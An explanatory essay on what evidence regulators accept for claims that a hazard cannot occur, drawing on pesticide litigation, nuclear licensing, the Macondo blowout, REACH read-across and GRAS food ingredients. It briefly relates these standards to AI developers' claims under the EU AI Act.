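# Evidence for claims that a hazard cannot occur: what regulators accept, and what AI developers would have to show

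## What it means to claim that a hazard cannot occur

In many industries, a company needs a regulator's permission to do things such as sell a pesticide, run a reactor, market a drug or fly a new type of aircraft. To get or keep that permission, the company submits filings, which consist of application forms, test reports, risk analyses and legal argument. The filings usually include a statement that a particular bad thing will not happen, for example that an insecticide will not give people cancer, or that the steel shell around a reactor will not rust too thin before the licence runs out. A statement of this kind is a claim of no hazard, where "hazard" means a specified harm or an event that would cause it.

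Regulators cannot accept on trust every claim that a hazard cannot occur, and they cannot order a dedicated study (a test or investigation designed to find out whether a particular activity causes a particular harm) for every conceivable hazard. They therefore sometimes accept other evidence instead, under rules that differ considerably between nuclear power, chemicals, food, aviation and nature conservation. Developers of AI models now make claims of the same form, for instance that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, and EU law gives one version of that claim a formal role.

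How much evidence is enough depends on exactly what the company claims and on who loses if nobody can tell whether the claim is true.

### Four claims that sound alike

"There is no risk of X" can mean four different things, and applicants often pass from one to another within a page.

A claim that a hazard cannot occur may mean that the hazard is physically impossible. A laboratory that keeps far less uranium than a chain reaction needs can say that no chain reaction will start there, and accident statistics would not strengthen the claim. The claim follows from a law of nature and some facts about the site, so an opponent will dispute the facts, such as whether the inventory is up to date or whether a second delivery could arrive before the first has left.

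An aircraft maker cannot argue this way about the loss of all flight controls, because parts do break. It claims instead that the probability of the event is below a stated limit. For failures that would destroy the aircraft, US guidance sets this limit at about one in a billion per flight hour. A single crash would not strictly refute such a claim, and a year of safe flying provides little support for it, because no aircraft type flies close to a billion hours in a year.

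A company may also concede that people are exposed to something harmful but argue that the harm is too small to matter. Velsicol, the only manufacturer of the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane, argued this in the 1970s, in litigation that a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, decided in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977). Monitoring had found breakdown products of the two chemicals in the body fat of more than 90% of Americans. Velsicol answered that people ate far less than the "safe" dose, whether that dose came from a statistical formula or from the World Health Organization's acceptable daily intake. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the calculation. He found that the company's witnesses had made incomplete assumptions about the sources of people's exposure, and that nobody knew how sensitive humans were compared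 with mice, or how little of a carcinogen it takes to cause a cancer. One of the formula's inventors had criticised its use for a chemical that persists in the environment. The judges added that showing the average intake to be safe does not protect people who consume more than the average, such as small children, who drink far more milk.

The weakest of the four claims is that nobody has found the harm, because it leaves open whether the search was good enough to find it. For example, researchers had looked for cancers in people exposed to heptachlor and chlordane, but a court held that their studies so far gave no basis for calling the two chemicals safe.

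Separating these claims matters because evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A thousand clean test results cannot show that a hazard is impossible, and a proof that a pipe cannot burst from pressure does not show that a leak would be harmless. Some regulators combine claims deliberately. In nuclear safety, "practical elimination" covers accident sequences that are either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. More often, people combine claims by accident. Velsicol argued both that human exposure was too low to cause cancer and that the animal tests had not "conclusively" shown the chemicals to be carcinogens. The first argument is about the actual risk, but the second is about how much proof the government should require, so a company can win on it even if its product is dangerous.

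### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

When the evidence is weak or conflicting, the burden of proof determines which side wins. The term long covered two separate duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to come forward with some evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In that case, a coal miner named Andrew Ondecko had applied for disability benefits, and the judge found each side's evidence equally convincing. Under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, the claimant won a tie. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because federal procedural law puts the burden of persuasion on the party asking for an order, in this case the claimant.

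When a company claims that its product poses no hazard, the effect of missing evidence depends on who has the burden of proof. If nobody knows whether the product causes cancer, that is a reason to refuse it when the company has to show that it is safe, but the product stays on the market when the regulator has to show that it is harmful.

US nuclear law puts the burden of proof on the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden of proof* rule for hearings reads: unless the presiding officer orders otherwise, "the applicant or the proponent of an order has the burden of proof." The dispute over the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey is an example. Its operator, AmerGen, wanted to run the plant for another twenty years, but water had once leaked into the sand around the steel shell that encloses the reactor, and the shell had corroded. The sand had since been removed and the metal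 sealed with epoxy, and AmerGen proposed to check the shell's thickness periodically with ultrasound. After a two-day hearing, an NRC licensing board (2007) stated its finding in terms of the applicant's burden, writing that AmerGen "has demonstrated" that these checks, with the rest of its maintenance plan, gave "reasonable assurance" of an adequate safety margin.

The citizens' groups who opposed the renewal also had a burden. To get a hearing, they had to bring a specific objection on time and support it with facts and expert opinion. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), in which the Commission let the board's decision stand, the board split the groups' main objection into seven parts and admitted one, on how often AmerGen would measure. It rejected most of the others because the information behind them was not new. Later the groups pointed to a study by Sandia National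 Laboratories, which the NRC's own staff had commissioned. Sandia had used a factor of 0.207 for the shell's reduced strength where an older General Electric study had used 0.340, and the groups argued that the shell therefore needed to be thicker than AmerGen said. The board rejected that objection as late because General Electric's figure had been available for years. An applicant may therefore carry the burden of persuasion on every issue in a hearing, but the hearing covers only the issues its opponents get admitted. In March 2026 the Commission proposed, in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), that participants on both sides say more about the merits of an objection at the stage when it is first filed.

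Pesticide law explicitly divides the two duties. The EPA's hearing rules, in the eCFR's *Title 40* (the online edition of federal regulations) as of August 2026, require whoever wants to cancel a registration to present a case first, but "the ultimate burden of persuasion shall rest with the proponent of the registration." The EPA must therefore give a reason for doubt, which the manufacturer must then remove.

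Until 1964, a manufacturer could insist on registering a product "under protest". The Secretary of Agriculture, who then ran the registration system, had to register it even if he was convinced that it was useless and dangerous to human life. He could act against the product only once it was on sale across state lines, and then he had to prove his case. Congress abolished protest registration that year, and according to the D.C. Circuit it did so specifically to move the burden of proof from the government to the registrant.

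Velsicol challenged this allocation and lost. It argued that under the general procedural statute, the EPA had the burden of persuasion because it was the party asking for a suspension. The appeals court disagreed for two reasons. It held that "burden of proof" in the general statute meant only the duty to produce evidence, and that pesticide law in any case made its own arrangement, which the general statute allows. The Supreme Court rejected that reading of "burden of proof" in the miners' case in 1994, so the first reason no longer holds. The second does not depend on it, and the EPA's rule is still in its regulations.

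The burden can also shift during a case. Experimenters had fed chlordane to mice, and Velsicol objected that this proved nothing about people who inhale it or get it on their skin while treating a lawn. The court held that once the EPA had shown a hazard by one route of exposure, and had shown the chemical in human tissue, the company had to rebut the inference that other routes were hazardous too. Velsicol had not offered "even a medical theory" of why inhaling chlordane would be safe. Nobody had studied the question, and the lack of evidence counted against the company.

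The standard of proof, or how certain the decision-maker must be, is a separate matter. The heptachlor case shows how much it can matter. The administrative law judge who heard the evidence recommended against suspending the two chemicals because he was unwilling to find that they were "conclusively" carcinogens in laboratory animals. The head of the EPA adopted the judge's findings of fact but reached the opposite result. He said that the judge had used the wrong standard and that a probable showing was enough, though he also thought the evidence met the stricter test. The appeals court upheld him, stressing that a suspension is a preliminary step that can rest on respectable scientific authority even where other respectable scientists disagree.

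Legislators and courts have phrased the standard for claims of no hazard in many ways. Six of the phrases will come up again.

| Wording | Where it applies | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "reasonable certainty of no harm" | US limits on pesticide residues in food | Harm from a person's combined exposure to the residue, through food and other known routes outside work |
| "no reasonable scientific doubt" | EU permits for projects that may affect protected nature sites | The absence of adverse effects on the integrity of the site |
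| "reasonable degree of certainty" | US exemptions from the ban on land disposal of untreated hazardous waste | No migration of hazardous constituents out of the disposal unit or injection zone while the waste stays hazardous |
| "no significant impact" | US environmental review of federal decisions, including many permits | The effects of the decision on the environment; the finding spares the agency a full impact statement |
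| "extremely improbable" | US and EU certification of large aircraft | Each failure that would be catastrophic |
| "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | EU AI Act, for developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer's case that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to such models) |

The phrases describe different things, so they do not fall on a single scale of strictness. "Reasonable certainty" and "no reasonable scientific doubt" describe how sure the decision-maker must be. "Extremely improbable" describes the event, and a regulator could be very sure or only fairly sure that an event is extremely improbable. "No significant impact" describes the size of an effect. Under the hazardous-waste rule, an applicant must support a nearly absolute claim (no migration at all, possibly for thousands of years), but only to a reasonable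 degree of certainty. The EU's AI wording describes the quality of an argument and does not specify how certain the argument must leave its reader.

### What a search that found nothing is worth

If a harm would very probably have shown up had it been real, its failure to show up is evidence that it is not there. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore only half true. Finding no harm is little evidence, though, if nobody looked or nobody looked properly. The statistician David Parkhurst compares relying on a
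poor search to glancing around a messy garage, seeing no pliers and announcing that the garage contains none.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Let *h* be the probability that the hazard is real, as judged before the study. Let *d* be the study's detection power, the probability that it would have found the harm if the harm were real. Assume for now that the study never raises a false alarm. A null result, meaning a test that did not detect the harm it looked for, can then come about in two ways. Either the hazard is real and the study missed it, which has probability *h*(1 − *d*), or there is no hazard, which has probability 1 − *h*. The probability that the hazard is real after a null result is the share of the misses in the total:

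*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are harmful, so that *h*, the chance that any one of them is harmful before it is studied, is 10%. A study with a detection power of 20% detects 20 of the harmful products and clears the other 80 along with all 900 harmless ones. Of the 980 products with a clean result, 80 are harmful, or about 8.2%. A company can attach that clean result to its filing even though it barely lowers the probability of harm. A study with a detection power of 95% clears only 5 harmful products, so about 0.55% of the 905 products with a clean result are harmful.

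The starting point matters as much as the study:

| Probability before the study | After no study | After a weak null result (*d* = 20%) | After a strong null result (*d* = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 8.2% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 4.8% |

An untested product that initially looked harmless can be less likely to be hazardous than a suspicious one that has passed a demanding test. This is the sound part of the argument that some products need no dedicated study. The argument is weak because *h*, the probability of a hazard before testing, is a judgment, and the applicant has an incentive to estimate it low.

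Repeating a weak study helps if the repeats don't share a blind spot. Ten independent studies, each with a 20% chance of detecting a real hazard, would all miss it about 11% of the time, so ten null results would lower a 10% prior probability of the hazard to 1.2%. But if all ten share a blind spot, such as an insensitive strain of mouse or a short follow-up, the last nine add almost nothing. Testing alone also soon becomes insufficient for showing that a probability is very small. A single null result could lower the probability from 10% to one in a million only if the study would miss a real hazard less than once in 100,000 times.

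False alarms change little here. If the study wrongly flags 5% of harmless products, the weak null result leaves an 8.6% chance of harm instead of 8.2%. That chance depends much more on *d*, which companies seldom report and which varies with the size of the harm. A feeding trial may be almost sure to reveal a tripling of tumours but very unlikely to detect a rise of a few percent. In the heptachlor case, one of the principles the EPA applied to cancer evidence was that a negative result may only reflect how few animals the experimenters used and how insensitive those animals were compared with the human population. Detection also depends on the pathologist. Five pathologists who later re-examined the material from a 1959 rat study found that the original evaluation had underdiagnosed liver cancer.

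### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who has to decide without certainty may approve a harmful activity or refuse a harmless one. The first mistake injures people. The second deprives the company of sales and its customers of the product, and it can also lead to deaths if the product would have prevented some other harm. The EPA weighed both risks in the heptachlor case. It ended most uses of the two chemicals but let production for corn continue until August 1976, so that farmers had time to change how they controlled pests.

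Scientists call these two mistakes Type I and Type II errors. In the usual test of a chemical, the researcher starts from the "null hypothesis" that it has no effect and rejects this only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. A Type I error is reporting an effect that does not exist, and a Type II error is missing one that does. By convention, researchers limit the rate of Type I errors to 5% or 1%. They have no comparable convention for Type II errors and often do not calculate their rate.

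The environmental economist Talbot Page objected in 1978 that, for toxic chemicals, this convention wrongly puts avoiding false alarms ahead of catching real hazards. A false alarm loses the modest benefits of one product, while a missed hazard may lead to a catastrophe. The convention also presumes that a chemical is harmless and leaves anyone who suspects otherwise to disprove it, whatever the law says about the burden of proof. The law professor David Adelman, in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (2004), accepts much of this complaint but rejects the usual remedy of relaxing the 5% level. He points out that a significance level is a test's error rate, not a standard of proof. A result that is significant at 5% does not mean that harm is 95% certain, though the D.C. Circuit once read it that way in a case about leaded petrol.

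Relaxing the level can also help less than running a larger study. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, if the weak study is an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it leads the regulator to approve 80 harmful products and refuse 45 harmless ones. Doubling the false-alarm rate to 10% raises the test's detection power only from 20% to about 32%, so the regulator approves 68 harmful products and refuses 90 harmless ones. Keeping the 5% level and using four times as many animals reduces the harmful approvals to about 52 and leaves the wrong refusals at 45. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm would still prefer the relaxed level to the original one, so Page's point holds. But the larger study is better than both, and only a company that expects to lose from ambiguity has much reason to pay for it.

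Adelman proposes changing the starting assumption. In an equivalence test, the researcher presumes that the chemical's toxicity is at least some amount *x* and drops that presumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. A small or sloppy study then leaves the chemical under suspicion, whereas in the usual test the same study would have made the chemical look safe. The Food and Drug Administration already requires equivalence tests from makers of generic drugs, who have to show that their product behaves like the original. Jerzy Neyman, who helped to invent modern significance testing but not the habit of always starting from "no effect", would probably have approved. In his 1950 textbook he told readers to decide first which mistake was more important to avoid, and to choose the hypothesis under test accordingly.

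Someone has to choose *x*, the amount of harm that will count as nothing, before the data come in, and no experiment can determine what it should be. Adelman expects some environmentalists to reject any official figure, and he replies that the 5% level is just as arbitrary but less visible. The choice is unavoidable because *x* cannot be zero, since every finite study is compatible with some harm too small for it to detect. A company that relies on tests can therefore show at best that any harm is smaller or rarer than a stated amount, and it needs a different kind of argument to claim that the harm cannot happen.

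## Claims accepted without a dedicated study

A regulator that accepts a claim of no hazard without a dedicated study is assuming that the harm was unlikely to begin with. Regimes differ mainly in who may make this assumption and whether anyone else reviews the reasoning behind it.

| Route | Who decides against a new study | What goes on paper | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion from US environmental review | The agency that issues the permit, for a whole class of actions at once | A definition of the class, and often a short form for the individual project | The agency itself, and a court if someone sues |
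| Waiver in an EU chemical registration | The company | A scientific justification for each missing study | The EU chemicals agency, for a fraction of the files, usually after sales have begun |
| US food ingredient "generally recognized as safe" | The company, or experts it hires | The company's reasons, which it may keep to itself | Nobody, unless the company volunteers a notice or a problem comes to light |

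### Exempting a whole class of projects

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental impacts for every major action that would significantly affect the environment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Granting a permit counts as a federal action, so the requirement extends to private drilling and construction. When an agency expects no significant effect, or is unsure, it normally writes a shorter environmental assessment, which can end in a finding of no significant impact.

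A categorical exclusion lets an agency approve a project without a dedicated study of its environmental effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Modifications of the Application of NEPA* describes these exclusions as covering types of action known to have only minimal environmental effect. Routine maintenance of a federal building is a typical example. The agency justifies the exclusion once, when it creates it, and every later project of that type can rely on that justification.

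By law, an exclusion covers actions that "normally" have no significant effect, which implies that some will. Agencies therefore recognise "extraordinary circumstances", in which a project in an excluded class still needs a review. In 2009, the Interior Department's list included projects with highly uncertain and potentially significant effects, and projects with unique or unknown risks. The exception is sensible but hard to apply, because an official has to recognise, without a study of the project, that its risks are unknown.

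Agencies' duties when information is missing have changed several times. From 1979, federal rules required an agency to disclose the gap and determine whether the missing facts were essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives. If they were, the agency ordinarily had to obtain them. If the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get the facts, it had to describe the worst case and its probability, and weigh the need for the project against the risk.

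Critics complained that agencies could always imagine a worse case, and in 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that wrote the rules, dropped the requirement for a worst-case analysis but kept the duty to obtain essential information. An agency that could not obtain it had to write down what was missing, why it mattered, what credible evidence existed and what accepted scientific methods implied. The analysis had to cover unlikely catastrophes, provided it rested on credible evidence and not "pure conjecture". In 2020 the council lowered the cost that excused an agency from obtaining information from "exorbitant" to "unreasonable". The rules still had a section on incomplete or unavailable information in 2023 (Council on Environmental Quality, 2023).

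In June 2023 Congress added its own version to the statute. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets an agency choosing between a full statement and a short assessment use any reliable data source. The agency need not undertake new research unless the research is "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and its cost and time frame are not unreasonable.

These conditions resemble the old ones, but the default has changed. The old rule required an agency to get the information unless an exception applied, whereas the statute requires research only if every condition holds. An agency can now cite delay, as well as cost, as a reason not to do the research. The provision also doesn't require an agency to describe the gaps it cannot fill, as the old rule did.

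Categorical exclusions are exempt from even this reduced duty. Congress put them in a subsection of the U.S. Code on "threshold determinations", which lists the cases where an agency need not prepare any environmental document. The clause on new research applies only to the next subsection. Congress also let agencies use one another's exclusions.

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its rules in 2025, so in 2026 agencies apply the statute through their own procedures. Several have moved most of these procedures from binding regulations into handbooks, including the Interior Department, which kept its exclusions and its extraordinary-circumstances test in regulation. Agencies now have a general duty to disclose missing information only if their own procedures include one. Opponents can still challenge an exclusion in court, but judges mainly consider whether the agency's reasoning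 was adequate.

### The Macondo well

In February 2009 BP filed a plan to drill two exploratory wells at its Macondo prospect in the Gulf of Mexico, in nearly 5,000 feet of water. The Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that then both leased and regulated offshore oil fields, deemed the plan formally submitted on 10 March and approved it on 6 April, within the thirty days the law allowed.

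BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) states several times in its environmental analysis that an accidental oil spill is unlikely, but gives no probability or evidence. It says that a spill from a blowout would be "unlikely to have an impact" because of the industry's proven response equipment and technology. The plan gives more specific reasons for expecting no serious harm to beaches: the site was 48 miles from shore, response crews would be available, and a 2002 government study indicated little risk of oil reaching the coast.

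The argument about beaches depended on the site's distance from shore, which BP reported carelessly. Elsewhere in the same plan, it described the site both as about 190 miles from the nearest shoreline and as "within ten miles seaward of the coastline". Both descriptions look left over from plans for other wells. The agency's approval letter did not mention the discrepancy and warned only about shallow gas and possible water flow.

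Much of the plan consists of notes that BP did not have to supply a blowout scenario, a computer model of a spill, a site-specific response plan, a discussion of how it would respond to a spill at the site, or a description of measures to reduce environmental damage. The Associated Press (2010) traced the missing blowout scenario to a 2008 notice in which the agency exempted some Gulf projects from the general requirement to include one. The agency told the reporters that BP had met the conditions for the exemption.

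The same agency insisted on dedicated studies of other subjects, but it demanded no specific evidence about the event that could do the most damage. The agency had listed the block as a likely place for historic shipwrecks, so BP submitted an archaeological assessment. A contractor surveyed the sea floor with an unmanned underwater vehicle in January 2009, and BP reported no sign of wreckage within 1,500 feet of either well. BP also filed several pages of instructions for securing the rig before a hurricane, which included putting the televisions on the floor.

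On a form comparing worst cases, BP put the uncontrolled flow from a blowout at 162,000 barrels a day. It then certified that it could respond "to the maximum extent practicable" to a discharge of that size, since its regional response plan already covered 300,000 barrels a day. But estimating how much oil will escape also requires an estimate of how many days the well will flow.

The waived blowout scenario would have required BP to estimate the flow rate, total volume and maximum duration of a blowout, and to say how long a relief well would take to drill. BP had allotted 100 days to drill each Macondo well. If a relief well took equally long, BP's own daily figure implied a spill of about 16 million barrels, which would have been hard to reconcile with the statement that a blowout was unlikely to have an impact. BP's regional plan of June 2009 put the worst case for sites more than ten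 miles offshore at only 177,400 barrels in total, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Another BP leak* (2010).

The agency also gave the project a categorical exclusion on 6 April. Three earlier reviews of the area had concluded that a massive spill was unlikely, according to the press report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study* (2010). The Washington Post reported at the time that one of these reviews put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels. That figure does not describe the worst accident at a particular deepwater well, though it may have been a fair estimate for a typical accident in the Gulf. Eleven days before the explosion, BP was lobbying for wider use of such exclusions.

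The well blew out on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, and about 4.1 million barrels of oil had spilled by the time BP capped the well in mid-July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*. That was 23 times the total that the Environmental Defense Fund had found in the regional plan. Although the average daily flow was only about a third of the rate on BP's form, the certificate of readiness was worthless, because nobody had equipment ready that could stop a well flowing a mile under water.

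A BP spokesman told the Associated Press that the accident was "clearly unprecedented" and that the company had never experienced a blowout at such a depth, CBS News reported. The depth was unprecedented, but in 1979 the Ixtoc I well, in shallow water on the Mexican side of the Gulf, had blown out and spilled roughly three million barrels over more than nine months. Whether the accident had a precedent therefore depends on whether the relevant history covers only deepwater wells, of which there had been few and none had caused a disaster, or all offshore wells in the Gulf, including Ixtoc I.

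President Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate. In January 2011, it concluded that the blowout was preventable and resulted from a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. The cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back the oil and gas, and the crew then misread a pressure test that should have revealed this. The Commission found that management failures underlay these mistakes, and that the regulator lacked the resources and technical expertise to prevent them.

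The Commission found that the agency had carried out no meaningful environmental review of the Macondo well, and criticised the thirty-day limit as too short for one. It also found that BP had copied part of its regional response plan from government websites without checking whether the material applied to the Gulf. The agency had also approved this plan, which as a result listed sea lions and walruses among the local wildlife.

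The missing blowout scenario could have shown that no means of containing the oil existed while there was still time to build one. It probably would not have prevented the blowout, since the fatal decisions about cement and pressure tests came a year after the plan. The Interior Department evidently saw the value of such scenarios, because in June 2010 it began to require them for new exploration plans. In August it restricted the use of categorical exclusions for deepwater drilling.

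### Chemicals that resemble other chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, known as REACH, requires a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it. The law sets a standard list of studies for registration, which grows at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. A company may omit a listed study if it justifies the omission in its registration file. The law calls this an "adaptation" of the requirements.

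An annex to the law lists three general grounds for an adaptation. The first is that a test is technically impossible, for instance because the substance catches fire on contact with air. The second is that people and the environment are exposed to so little of the substance that the result would not matter. The company must show either that this holds for every use over the substance's whole life cycle or that it keeps the substance under strict containment. The third is that the test is scientifically unnecessary because other evidence already answers the question. That evidence could be older data, computer predictions, experiments on cells, or studies of a similar substance.

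The law also limits how a company can use a weak study. A company that argues from low exposure needs a safe dose to compare the exposure with. It may not take that dose from a short screening test for reproductive harm to justify skipping the full study of harm to the unborn. Otherwise, a company could avoid ever running a sensitive test because an insensitive one had found no effect.

Most adaptations use read-across, in which a company applies the result of a study on one substance to a similar substance. But similar substances can differ in toxicity. Ethylene glycol and propylene glycol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. The body turns ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze, into oxalic acid, which damages the kidneys. It turns propylene glycol, a food additive, largely into lactic acid, which muscles produce anyway.

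A company making a read-across argument therefore has to show that two molecules have similar structures and explain why the similarity extends to the property in question. It might show that both substances break down into the same products in the body, or that toxicity changes regularly along a series of related substances. The existing study it relies on must also measure what the missing study would have measured, over a comparable or longer period of exposure.

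Companies often use these options. The fourth report on the subject from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), summarised in ALTEX, a journal on alternatives to animal experiments, covered more than 12,000 substances. Companies had used at least one adaptation to avoid an animal test for about 70% of them. According to slides published by EFSA (2025), the EU's food-safety authority, companies use read-across in about 25% of the cases in which they have to meet a standard information requirement.

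According to the same slides, read-across arguments often fail the legal requirements when ECHA checks them, and are inadequate to ensure safe use. ECHA has complained that companies often provide too little scientific evidence for them. The consultancy CIRS notes in *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives* that companies rely on adaptations more for cancer, reproductive harm and the effects of repeated doses than for simple tests such as those for acute poisoning. These three effects are the most expensive to study, and a superficial resemblance between molecules is least informative about them.

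ECHA's checks do not show what share of all waivers are bad. The agency chooses many files because something in them looks doubtful, so the checked files probably fail more often than the rest. A failed argument does not mean that the substance is dangerous, only that the company has not shown what it claimed. When ECHA rejects a justification, it can order the study. Personal Care Insights' *Policies toward full replacement of animal testing underway* reports that animal testing for long-term effects had increased over three years, mainly because compliance checks had found inadequate adaptations.

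When ECHA checks a file that omits a test, it assesses the company's justification for the omission. The law requires the agency to check at least a fifth of the files in each tonnage band, but it does so after registration, so a company with a poor justification can sell the substance for years before anyone asks for the missing study.

EU law also limits testing by permitting new tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. For many of the longer studies, a company must submit a proposal to ECHA before it begins, and outsiders can then offer scientific information that might make the study unnecessary. In the first round, from August 2009 to July 2012, ECHA published 817 proposals covering 480 substances. A coalition of animal-protection groups commented on nearly half of them, according to *Experiences of the REACH testing proposals system to reduce animal testing*. ECHA may therefore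 have to stop a company from running an unnecessary study, as well as order companies to run studies they wrongly left out.

### Ingredients that companies clear themselves

American food law lets a company decide for itself whether an ingredient is exempt from approval. Since 1958, manufacturers have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before putting a new additive in food, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. Congress meant the exemption to spare manufacturers from filing needless applications for ingredients like vinegar and flour.

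According to the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, a company that claims the exemption on the basis of scientific studies needs, on paper, the same quantity and quality of evidence as it would for approval of the substance as an additive. The studies must ordinarily also be public, which additive approval does not require, because experts cannot generally recognise a substance as safe if they cannot read about it. However, the company can conclude for itself that the substance is safe and start selling it without FDA review and without notifying anyone.

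A company may rely on experience instead of studies for a substance that people ate before 1958, if it can show a substantial history of consumption by a significant number of people. Common use is good evidence against harms that appear quickly and are easy to trace to their cause, but poor evidence against a modest rise in a disease that is already common. For example, people would have noticed if vinegar made them ill soon after they ate it.

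Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, are the standard example of a hazard that went unnoticed during long use. Americans ate them for most of the twentieth century, and manufacturers treated them as generally recognized as safe (GRAS) because of that history. In 2013 the FDA estimated that removing them from food could prevent up to 20,000 heart attacks and 7,000 deaths a year, and in 2015 it ruled that they were no longer GRAS. Nobody could have noticed those deaths from ordinary use alone, because heart disease kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year anyway. Researchers found the effect through feeding trials and studies that followed large groups of people for years.

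*Data Gaps in Toxicity Testing of Chemicals Allowed in Food in the United States* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined the FDA's database for feeding studies, in which researchers give animals a chemical in their food. In that database, only 21.6% of the chemicals that companies add directly to food had the feeding studies needed to estimate a safe dose, and only 6.7% had data on reproductive or developmental harm. The sample included formally approved additives as well as substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), and some companies may hold studies that never reached the database. But for most of these chemicals, an outsider could not tell from the FDA's records why anyone considered them safe.

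The other study, Neltner and colleagues' *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe*, examined who assessed safety in the 451 GRAS notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. The assessment was made by an employee of the manufacturer in 22.4% of the notices, by an employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose in 13.3%, and by an expert panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64.3%. No notice relied on a standing panel chosen by an independent third party. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels.

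The legal test is whether experts in general recognise a substance as safe, and a few people whom manufacturers keep choosing are a poor sample of those experts. This does not prove that any particular assessment was wrong, and someone who has sat on 128 panels presumably knows the subject. The study covered only companies that had volunteered to show the FDA their reasoning. According to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory*, companies had introduced at least 1,000 other substances by 2011 without any notice or public safety data.

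A company that does send a notice risks little. If the FDA raises doubts, the company can ask it to stop evaluating the notice, and some products have stayed on the market afterwards. In other cases the agency learns about an ingredient when people report problems after eating it. In 2022 hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, a protein powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA could not establish that the flour was the cause, but in 2024 it concluded that tara flour was not GRAS. The flour lacked both a history of safe use in food and adequate safety data, which the manufacturer should have been able to find out before it sold the dish.

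On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed making the notices compulsory. The National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) describes this as a reversal, since the agency had long held that a compulsory system would take too many resources and that enforcement after sale was enough. Companies would have to explain why they consider a substance GRAS, except for uses the FDA has already dealt with. For substances already on sale, companies could submit a shortened filing during the first year and would not have to include the safety data at the outset.

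The proposal would do more to disclose claims of no hazard than to change who decides on them. The FDA would check within 45 days whether a notice was complete enough to review (National Law Review, *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule*), but a company could keep selling the ingredient before and during the review. The standard of evidence would stay the same (Mondaq, *US Food And Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule*). A company that ignored the notice requirement would not automatically lose the right to sell the ingredient, but it would become a higher priority for FDA investigation (Mondaq, *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026).

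Even the FDA's proposal to require GRAS notices may not survive a lawsuit. *Self-GRAS No More*, by the law firm AGG, quotes the agency's 2016 admission that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require them. The FDA is taking comments until 9 December 2026, and companies would have 18 months to comply once a final rule took effect. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that FDA officials were still defending the plan at a mid-October webinar as a way to see what enters the food supply without abolishing the GRAS exemption.

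### What makes a waiver more than an assertion

Regulators have good reasons to grant waivers. A two-generation reproduction study in rats can cost hundreds of thousands of euros and use more than a thousand animals. If the answer is already clear, the study wastes money, animals, and the time of the officials who have to read the report. Drug regulators waive some studies for similar reasons. Requiring every test would also favour large companies and make the few important studies harder to find among many pointless ones.

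The argument from settled knowledge is the strongest of these, but it requires earlier work that settled the question. An applicant should be able to cite that work and explain why it applies to the new case. In a good read-across argument, a company might claim that two substances break down into the same products within minutes. A chemist can test that claim without repeating the animal study, and if it is false, the waiver is no longer justified. BP's statement that a spill was "unlikely" included no such premise for a reviewer to check.

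The earlier work an applicant cites may be solid but cover too broad a class. In an invented example, a regulator exempts 1,000 wells, of which 950 are in shallow water and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major blowout, while 50 are in deep water and have a 1 in 200 chance. The average chance is about 1 in 2,900 per well, which may look low enough to justify an exemption. But the 50 deep wells account for nearly three-quarters of the expected blowouts, and a blowout there would be hardest to stop. Excluding the whole class obscures their higher risk, and the extraordinary-circumstances test helps only if an official asks how a deep well differs from the others.

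The need for a study also depends on how severe the harm could be. A 1% chance of a spill that ruins a coastline is a strong reason for a study and a 1% chance of disturbing a car park is not, though both could be called "unlikely". The old federal rule on missing information took severity into account by requiring agencies to consider catastrophes even when their probability was low. However, the rule applied only to full impact statements, so it did not cover projects that an agency excluded at the start.

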